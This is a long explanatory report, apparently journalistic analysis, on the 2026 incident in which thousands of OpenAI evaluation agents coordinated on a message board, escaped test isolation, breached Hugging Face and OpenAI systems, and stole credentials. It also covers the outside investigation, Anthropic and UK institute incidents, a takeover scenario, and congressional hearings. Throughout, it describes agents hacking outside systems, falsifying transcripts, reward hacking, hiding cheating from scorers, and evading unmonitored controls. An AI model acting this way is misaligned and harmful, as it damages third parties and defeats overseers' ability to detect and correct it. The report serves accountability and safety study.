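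According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one underlying server. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system. They also proposed a change to a private code repository, but it never reached the live service.

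Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or CyberGym. They also read some technical records of search queries. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI identified four accounts on other services that the agents had used without permission, including one where they stored data.

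The agents did modest harm given the access they had. By July 12, they could modify parts of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. An attacker seeking to cause disruption or extort money could have done far more damage with the same access. The agents mostly looked for information about a test, and this narrow aim probably limited the damage more than any remaining barrier did.

### The break-in at OpenAI

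Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research computers. This did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI treats it as separate. On July 9, an agent replaced a trusted program from the package service with its own software to try to get its target to load it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded the software. On July 13, agents regained administrator control of the package service.

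In the most serious break-in, on July 19, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. In a separate run that day, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the package service. The intruders read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. These included credentials for the security tool OpenAI was using to watch for intrusions. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products.

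The same tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, more than two and a half hours before the agents read the secrets. At 17:34, an agent captured a flag by solving its challenge in the intended way. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

### Detection and the first public accounts

Hugging Face detected the attack first. Its security system, which uses language models to sort warnings, connected several signs of the intrusion. The agents had broken in on a Saturday, and the company later improved its alerts so that serious ones would reach a responder within minutes on any day.

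When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attackers' logs with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. It announced the intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but not which model the system used or who had been running it.

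OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. After the alert about its own systems on July 19, it found Hugging Face credentials among the material its agents had collected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

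OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 and said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This is true of the alert on July 19, but Hugging Face had shut the agents out of its own systems six days earlier. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

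OpenAI could have found out much sooner. It already had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these evaluations. METR's reassurance in May had rested partly on monitors being able to read what agents were thinking. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. Still, the agents had discussed their plans openly for days.

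The July 21 announcement named GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned an unreleased model, and described a search for test solutions. Neither the announcement nor an update a week later mentioned the message board or the agents' cooperation. OpenAI first disclosed the board on August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

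## How outside researchers investigated, and how far their findings reach

Much of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. On July 29, eight days after disclosing its role in the attack, OpenAI announced that it was working with METR and Redwood on an outside assessment, which would also inform its own technical report. The investigators and OpenAI published separate accounts on August 26, which differ on the agents' goals and on how unusual the incident was.

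### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They went back because their first set of records was too limited to support firm conclusions.

| Visit | Records available | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts at first and 285 by the end; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
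| August 5–6 | The same 285 transcripts and the full message board | How agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of messages they sent, but not how well they coordinated |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts | How the large joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified some records |

The copy of the message board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The investigators sorted the entries into roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

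OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators at first identified the agents behind only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts found with a simple search for ExploitGym runs that mentioned the board. When the investigators tested the combined set with 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

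The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of some project, but the fuller records showed them on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. They also learned then that agents had falsified transcripts. They would have missed both findings if they had stopped after the two planned days.

Even the final set contains only agents that found the board. Roughly 1,200 agents were on it, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. The investigators' percentages describe only agents on the board, so readers cannot tell from them how many agents with an impossible task reported the problem and stopped.

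The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from clock readings that agents happened to see. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The largest errors came near the start or end of a run and in stretches with few clock readings. The overall sequence of the attack is therefore reliable, but claims about which agent first had an idea are sometimes less certain.

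### Questions outside the agreement

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were very similar to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the misbehaviour.

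The investigators concluded that the test contributed to the incident, partly because it included impossible tasks and partly because its tasks involved existing software, which gave agents reasons to explore the package service. The agreement excluded the question of how OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved this way.

The outside investigation also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, which left out the first message boards in May and the break-in at OpenAI on July 19. Nearly all the records dated from July 7 or later.

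METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the attackers. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore report the reasons agents wrote down, but could not test whether those reasons caused the behaviour. With access to the model, they could have repeated the test with one thing changed, such as giving agents only solvable tasks or telling them that nobody would check how they got the flag.

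### AI agents investigating AI agents

If the average transcript contained three million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly a century of full-time work to read all 1,300. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. OpenAI turned off safeguards that had initially interfered with this work. Hugging Face had run into the same problem with commercial models. By the third visit, OpenAI had raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

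The researchers ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as tampering with records or trying to warn a human. Other AI agents then studied the results and wrote them up. Altogether, the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The three researchers checked what they could, but they frequently had to rely on the agents' judgement because short excerpts were often hard to understand without context. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers took a while to catch some of these errors.

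GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In July, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the write-up, it suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

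Because of this bias, the findings may understate how deceptive the attackers were. The investigators also worried that their AI helpers had exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were, so the findings on coordination may be too strong. The figure of about 700 attackers depends on the judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified what each agent was doing, whereas a simple text search can find the agents that used the board.

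Cotra said the investigators did not believe the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm this, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". His main conclusion was that researchers lack good ways to understand or oversee what large groups of AI agents do. The agents doing the analysis were about as capable as those under investigation. In a future investigation, researchers may have to study agents more capable than any they can trust to read the records.

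### What an altered transcript can still prove

About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The investigators' earlier search for deception missed this kind of tampering. Their later, dedicated search also missed at least one case, by PHASEONE10841, so the true share is probably higher.

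Because some transcript entries were falsified, the recorded commands and results are weaker evidence than the agents' written reasoning, especially after an agent has prepared the falsification technique. The reasoning is still fairly good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, because they showed no sign of disguising it. Preparing the technique left traces in the transcript, which can help a careful reader work out where the commands and results become less reliable.

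The best check is a second record that the agent could not alter. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on July 13, and the transcripts show agents losing access then. The message board is a less secure check because agents might have changed old messages. OpenAI copied it on July 20, the day after agents gained administrator access to the computers running it. Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to edit or delete messages but none that succeeded, and thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy. However, they had no transcripts from July 19 to check this against.

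An agent could also have falsified its transcript so well that nobody noticed. The investigators doubt this happened because they saw only crude tests, and would expect a perfect forgery to come after some better attempts. The argument is reasonable for July, when agents improved the technique by trial and error and shared their progress on the board. It would be weaker for a more capable model that could succeed on its first attempt.

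### How much control OpenAI had over the findings

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Their private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the chains of thought. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main research model was trained and used. As a safeguard, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that was not noted in the text, and they wrote that it had not.

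The company also gave feedback on several drafts, and the investigators edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledge that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but say they stand by their claims and conclusions.

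Critics argued that the terms were far too restrictive for such a serious incident. Three people had six days to investigate, OpenAI set the limits, and the main model was unavailable. Some objected to calling the report independent, because OpenAI could refuse to invite the investigators back if it disliked their findings. One critic wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that Congress require this if companies would not offer it.

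In their report, Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement, describing OpenAI as very forthcoming and saying that its willingness to share more data on request sets a strong precedent. The history of their requests partly supports both sides. On August 3, they asked for a much fuller set of records. OpenAI said this would take substantial extra time, and the investigators agreed to continue without it as long as they could describe what was missing. The draft they submitted on August 7 warned that they had records of only a minority of the relevant activity. On August 15, they were back at OpenAI with a nearly complete set of transcripts.

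The investigators therefore seem to have gained some influence from their right to publish the gaps in their evidence, but only over questions already in the agreement. Platformer describes OpenAI's decision to let them investigate as a "voluntary step", and the company could have stopped cooperating after the first visit.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI's technical report covers much that the investigators could not, including the warning signs in May and June, the break-in on July 19 and the company's planned changes. OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to help validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

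In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent took administrator control of its environment, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI searched the records of its training runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had both increased as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become much more common but did become more serious.

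These findings fit poorly with OpenAI's description of the attack as "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". OpenAI lists impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals. Its own evidence shows that training had been strengthening the habits involved, though that exact combination of events may have been unusual. The company also says it is difficult to ensure that every training task can be solved as intended.

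The two reports also differ on the agents' aims. OpenAI writes that they tried to cheat "by finding the solutions online", while Wijk and colleagues found that most attackers mainly wanted to understand the scorer. This difference affects what OpenAI needs to fix, because hiding the answers more securely would do little to stop agents that already have them and are looking for a way to make their cheating look legitimate.

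OpenAI had a draft containing the finding about falsified transcripts a week before publication, but its own report still includes an assurance that tampering did not affect the logs provided to its graders and monitors.

### A badly isolated test, or a problem with the agents' aims

One reading of the incident is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test without properly isolating it. In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026), cybersecurity and AI expert Junade Ali said that "an offensive cybersecurity agent was given indirect access to the internet," which allowed it to escape in an attempt to cheat on a benchmark. Ali spoke on July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role and before the public knew about the message board or the falsified records.

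Later evidence partly supports this reading. OpenAI had turned off safeguards it uses in its products, and agents escaped through a service the company had deliberately left accessible to them. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym when run with a commercial product's software and instructions.

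This is a large improvement, but it may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. The same reduction would have cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven. In July, hundreds of agents followed the one that broke in first. A smaller group might have been too small to get much further, but OpenAI measured how likely a model is to attack, so its result does not show what a few attackers could achieve together.

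On May 8, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open the files it needed, so it tried, and failed, to compromise the package service to get them. Nobody had asked it to break into anything, though Ali's description also makes the problem sound specific to agents that someone has told to hack.

Cotra, by contrast, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments was a "losing battle". She said agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motives, "they are going to try their hardest to find holes in your security." She compared the July agents to students who steal an answer key, then try to find and replace the surveillance footage that could expose them.

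Her argument depends on the agents having known that they were out of bounds, since an agent that had misunderstood its instructions might need only clearer ones. The evidence that they knew is strong. Some agents acknowledged it in writing, and the investigators found none that concluded the attack was part of the task. The investigators saw such knowledge in several separate runs, but they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for it, so they cannot say exactly how common it was.

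It is less clear that security measures are bound to fail. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about in early July, and agents were back on the internet within a day or so of the tests resuming. This supports Cotra's view, but OpenAI had kept the package service that agents had already broken into, and removed it from these environments only after July 19. The incident therefore shows how agents respond to partial repairs, but provides little evidence of how they would fare against much stricter isolation. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making models act as their developers intend) as of security. Its plans include stronger isolation and training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken.

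Cotra also published a personal assessment that went well beyond the joint report, and said she was not speaking for METR or the other investigators. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the takeover she had in mind, agents would first set up a rogue deployment inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They would then draw in newer models as the company handed over more of its work, until the group controlled the development of future AI. By then, governments and armed forces might also depend on AI. She expected the most advanced agents to be able to take the first step, a lasting hidden deployment, within about six months, but she did not predict a takeover in that time.

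Cotra's figure is her impression of how far agents had moved, not a probability. Earlier cases typically involved a single agent altering a test or opening an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days, and some risked their own tasks to help the others. Her argument is weakest on why agents would want to stay hidden, because the July agents wanted to pass a test and rarely thought about deceiving people. She acknowledges that they were not trying hard to be stealthy, but thinks they could easily have been stealthy if they had focused on fooling human investigators instead of the scorer. The investigators could not test this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances.

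## From disclosure to a Senate hearing, July to September 2026

Members of Congress proposed new laws within two days of OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, but their inquiries moved more slowly. When Painter testified on September 30, OpenAI still had a day left to answer the senator chairing the hearing.

### The first bills

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let federal officials order a company to shut down a model that puts human life or the economy at risk. The Department of Homeland Security could intervene during a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model does something risky that its developer did not intend. A second bill, from a bipartisan group of six House members, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to independent security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit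 the auditors and create a new position to oversee AI security.

Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes both bills and an earlier proposal from Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. Warner wanted companies to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before public release, and he said the incident showed why such testing was needed.

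The proposed power to halt models would have been useful in the July attack only once someone knew which model to halt, and for days neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. Testing before release would have missed most of the attackers, which ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Audits might have helped more if they had covered how a company runs its own tests, because auditors could have noticed that OpenAI was not using its chain-of-thought monitors on cybersecurity evaluations.

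### Incidents at other companies

In late July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) summarises the findings. The incidents involved six runs and three models, and the earliest dated from April. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left a live connection.

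In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a software package on a public registry as part of a hacking exercise. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems whose owners had nothing to do with the test. The model had reasoned beforehand that doing this on the real internet would be an actual attack and "not okay", but it then decided that its surroundings were staged and published the package.

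Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to how Claude behaves when it has the opportunity to attack an outside system, because an agent can attack only a system it can reach. If just 600 of the runs had a live connection, for example, the rate among those would be one in 100.

OpenAI's agents often wrote during the attack that they were out of bounds, whereas in the Anthropic incidents, Claude's testers had given it false information and it had some reason to think its environment was simulated. Accurate instructions might have prevented the Anthropic incidents but would probably have done less at OpenAI. Still, Claude had seen the danger and then settled on the explanation that let it finish its task. An agent that reasons this way could also mistake a real system for a simulated one when nobody has misled it.

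On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions by agents during its own cybersecurity tests. A Claude Mythos 5 agent was responsible for 15 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The institute had allowed internet access in these tests and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm. These counts alone do not show that Claude was more dangerous, because they also depend on how many attempts each model made and at what tasks.

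OpenAI also disclosed on August 4 that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had seen them reach the internet after being told they had no access.

IST found the same conditions in the OpenAI, Anthropic and British incidents: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. In each case the agents seemed to be trying to complete a task or appear to have completed it, the same motive METR had found in its 44 earlier incidents. So isolation and monitoring were weak well beyond OpenAI. But these were all cybersecurity tests in which people had asked the agents to hack something, so they are weak evidence of how often agents break into outside systems during ordinary work.

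### What members of Congress asked OpenAI

| Date of letter | Senders | Request | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | Representatives Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez | A briefing | None stated |
| August 10 | Representative Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats | 23 answers and public release of the logs | August 24 |
| September 2 | Casar | Full answers to the August questions | September 15 |
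| September 9 | Senator Richard Blumenthal | Seven answers | September 24 |
| September 9 | Senator Josh Hawley | 16 answers and internal documents | October 1 |

Ogles, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Ramirez, its senior Democrat, both signed the July 31 letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice the attack while it was happening. They also pointed out that safety filters can fail to stop an attack and then prevent defenders from using the same models to study it, as Hugging Face had discovered.

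Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted much more, and the August 10 letter published by his office (2026) asks OpenAI to release its logs to the public. Many of its questions go beyond the attack. The letter asks how many times in the past year a model used inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. It also asks about a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests.

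OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. It referred Casar to material already public, including its Black Hat presentation, its August 26 account, the report by METR and Redwood, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Two days later, Casar (2026) called this "insufficient". He wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release", and complained that OpenAI had still not provided the logs.

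Casar's demand for a public release of the logs is the weaker part of this complaint. The message board contained working attack techniques and stolen credentials, so publishing everything could have helped other attackers. OpenAI could have removed the most dangerous parts or shown the records to congressional staff in private.

His complaint about unanswered questions was better supported. In a footnote to its reply, OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but it did not say how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. The published reports described the agents' instructions and how the test was scored but did not include the original text. According to Casar, OpenAI's reply also did not name any government agency that had received information about the incident, and no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied the reported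 disconnection of monitors.

Anthropic received a similar letter, and Casar considered its response no better. According to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), a press release from his office, the company also withheld its logs and did not say how often its internal models had acted outside their limits. The question of how often this happened was perhaps the most useful in either letter, because the answer would have shown whether the summer's incidents were unusual.

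### New evidence and a Republican investigation

Before Blumenthal wrote his letter, outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had apparently used the site to communicate for weeks. Blumenthal wrote that the researchers suggested OpenAI had known about this by June and had taken steps to cut off access (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked when the company had learned of it and why it had said nothing.

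The posts were potentially important evidence because they were on a site outside OpenAI's control, whereas METR and Redwood had relied on records the company gave them. But a post on an abandoned website does not prove who wrote it, so confirming the link still required OpenAI's records.

Blumenthal also asked for a list of every case in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. *Time* had quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. Several of his questions were about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3 while acknowledging that it was "less monitorable". Wijk and colleagues had largely established the agents' goals in the July attack, but a future investigation might not be able to do the same if the model's reasoning was harder to read.

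His letter overstates one finding when it describes agents planning to sacrifice themselves as decoys to protect the wider operation. The investigators reported that agents mostly risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others.

Hawley's letter became public on September 10, though Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack* gives its date as September 9. Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing the tests after staff had seen its agents misbehave. Axios' *Scoop* first reported his objection that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report. He asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind executives' decisions, and criticised the limited view OpenAI had given METR and Redwood. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, quotes his question to Altman: "Who is held liable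 when AI goes rogue?"

Republicans had been involved in the pressure on OpenAI since July, when Moran co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act and Ogles asked for a briefing. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* nevertheless argues that Hawley made that pressure bipartisan. Hawley mattered more than Moran or Ogles because he chaired a subcommittee and could call a hearing. His letter was a request rather than a subpoena, so it did not legally require OpenAI to hand over evidence. Casar and Blumenthal, as members of the minority party, had even less power to force a reply.

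The Next Web also notes that OpenAI's timeline had already answered many questions about what happened. The timeline did not show who authorised the restart of testing in July, or whom the team told after seeing an agent misbehave in late May. Only internal records or staff testimony could settle those points, so Hawley's request for documents may have been more valuable than his 16 questions.

In OpenAI's brief public reply, spokesperson Nate Evans called the incident "an important moment for AI safety" and said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI met Hawley's October 1 deadline. He held the hearing the day before the deadline, so senators could not count on having the company's answers when they questioned the witnesses.

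### No federal duty to disclose

No federal law required an AI developer to report that its agents had escaped a test or broken into another company, although some states had reporting rules and the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. On July 31, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen complained in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) that companies were building powerful systems "without legally binding standards for safety, security, transparency, or accountability". It called for a congressional investigation.

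Each company could therefore decide what counted as an incident and how much to say about it. IST found that the summer's disclosures varied in detail and judged the British institute's the most thorough. Anthropic had found its incidents by reviewing old runs, which it had no federal obligation to do. A company that looked less closely could appear safer, as was also true of METR's list of incidents.

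On September 9, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web. OpenAI has a commercial reason to support a federal rule, because it had already suffered the embarrassment of disclosure and the rule would put its competitors under the same obligation. But the rule would also address the gap that Casar and Blumenthal had run into.

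Other members of Congress wanted to go further. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar sponsored the House version. Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators on September 16, and the planned speakers included one of the researchers who had investigated the attack. ABC News cautions that Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies and that even narrow bills have repeatedly failed.

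### A lawsuit and a White House pledge

On September 29, the day before the hearing, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on two California laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The first forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission, or causing such access. The second, in force since January 1, bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

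Ruling out that defence does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST argues that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The warning signs in May and June partly support this, but OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after the attack was over. The case may therefore depend on whether a company must know that its agents are breaking into someone else's computers, or only that they are breaking the rules of a test. The second law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI might also object that its agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

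LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages. This court order would bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. The law already forbids such access, but a court can punish a company for disobeying an injunction. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious, as Liu notes.

Also on September 29, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met privately with AI executives. The White House announced that the executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values. The document says every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and calls for "layers of controls and audits", according to Roll Call. Trump called it "morally binding".

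Regulators and injured companies cannot enforce a moral commitment. It also leaves each company largely in charge of its own safety, as was already the case when OpenAI restarted its tests in July. The promised audits could still be useful if outsiders carry them out and publish what they find. Hawley instead announced plans that day for a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design.

### Altman declines to testify

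Hawley said at the hearing that he had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had received the invitation on Friday, five days before the hearing. The spokesperson did not dispute that Altman had declined or say that he would have come with more notice.

OpenAI said it was "deeply engaged with Congress" and had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* that Altman had gone to Washington on July 29 to talk to senators about the company's upcoming models. But meetings with senators do not normally involve an oath or a public transcript. None of the five witnesses on September 30 worked for OpenAI, so the senators had to ask outsiders what its agents had done.

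## What Painter told the subcommittee on September 30

Painter opened his written statement by telling the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". On the July attack, he presented the findings of three colleagues who had investigated it. Most of what he said about it is easy to check because METR had published the evidence five weeks earlier.

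### Six claims about the attack

Liu reports six claims that Painter made about the attack at the hearing. Most of them match the August report by Wijk and colleagues.

| Claim at the hearing | METR's evidence | Does the evidence go as far? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents | The August report, which has "tens of thousands" | The report's number is higher |
| Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board | OpenAI's records of the board | Yes |
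| They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | The same records | Yes |
| About 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face | An AI model's classification of what each agent was doing | Yes, as an estimate |
| The agents found ways to cheat, then spent days trying to conceal it | Chains of thought, board messages and falsified transcripts | Yes, but they were mostly hiding it from the scorer |
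| The attack was an "offshoot" of a more ambitious goal | The order of events and the reasoning of 100 attackers | Mostly |

According to Liu, Painter said the agents tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks. That claim is accurate. The agents were hiding from an automated scorer, but a listener at a hearing titled "Rogue AI" might assume they were hiding from OpenAI's staff.

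Outside the period METR examined, OpenAI's agents had done something closer to deceiving people. Moody (2026) quotes a description of the abandoned German website where agents had been posting since the spring. On May 26, they began making some edits from an account they had created with nearly the same username as one of the site's administrators. They had replaced a Latin "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks almost identical. The description does not explain why.

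### About 10,000 agents, or tens of thousands

Liu may have misheard, since "tens of thousands" sounds a lot like "ten thousand." Painter may also have simplified the number for a short talk. Other numbers from the hearing were also imprecise. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo described a swarm of approximately 1,000 attackers, but 700 took part in the attack and 1,200 were on the board.

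The difference changes how common the behaviour appears. If OpenAI launched 10,000 agents, 12 percent joined the board and 7 percent took part in the attack. If it launched 30,000, one number that fits the report's wording, the shares are 4 percent and just over 2 percent. Someone relying on Liu's number would then think the agents were three times as likely to join in.

Most of the agents never found the board, so neither set of percentages shows how an agent behaves when others invite it to attack a company. Better evidence is that more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board during the main wave took part, a share that doesn't depend on which total is right. The committee's recording can confirm what Painter said.

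### The attack as an "offshoot"

Painter told the senators that hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". By his account, OpenAI's first explanation, which The Decoder and others had repeated, was incomplete because the agents were not simply looking for solutions to the test.

The order of events supports him. In a summary on Redwood Research's website, Wijk and colleagues write that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face about two days later, when they already had the cheat and so had no need to steal flags.

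The attackers' writing also supports Painter, though less completely. Among the attackers whose reasoning the investigators had AI agents classify, only about 60 percent were mainly interested in the scorer. Painter described all the attackers as having a single goal, but many joined for other reasons.

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, before and after they broke into Hugging Face. If they had been unable to break in, they would probably have kept looking elsewhere for ways around the scorer.

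"Offshoot" describes how the attack began better than its size. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join, and it became their main activity for a time. The intrusion lasted about half of the five days between the start of the main board and the end of July 13.

The phrase "much more ambitious goal" could also mislead. The agents' methods were ambitious, but their goal was only to pass a test. A senator could easily have taken the phrase to mean that the agents were seeking power or a permanent escape, which the investigators did not find.

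### How far the pattern extends across the industry

The second subject of Painter's written statement was patterns in AI agent risks across the industry. METR's main evidence was the 44 incidents it had collected before the attack and its own tests of models from several companies.

METR had already identified much of the behaviour seen in July. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists breaking out of sandboxes, using exploits to reach the internet and erasing evidence as examples of overreach or deception. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes one of the 44 incidents, in which an agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running so that a check for altered files would not find it. The July agents' interest in changing records therefore had some precedent.

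This evidence is enough to show that cheating and overreach were not limited to OpenAI. The list includes many incidents from Anthropic, and Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute reported more cases over the summer. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents. They would have had little reason to do so if they thought the only fault was a badly isolated test.

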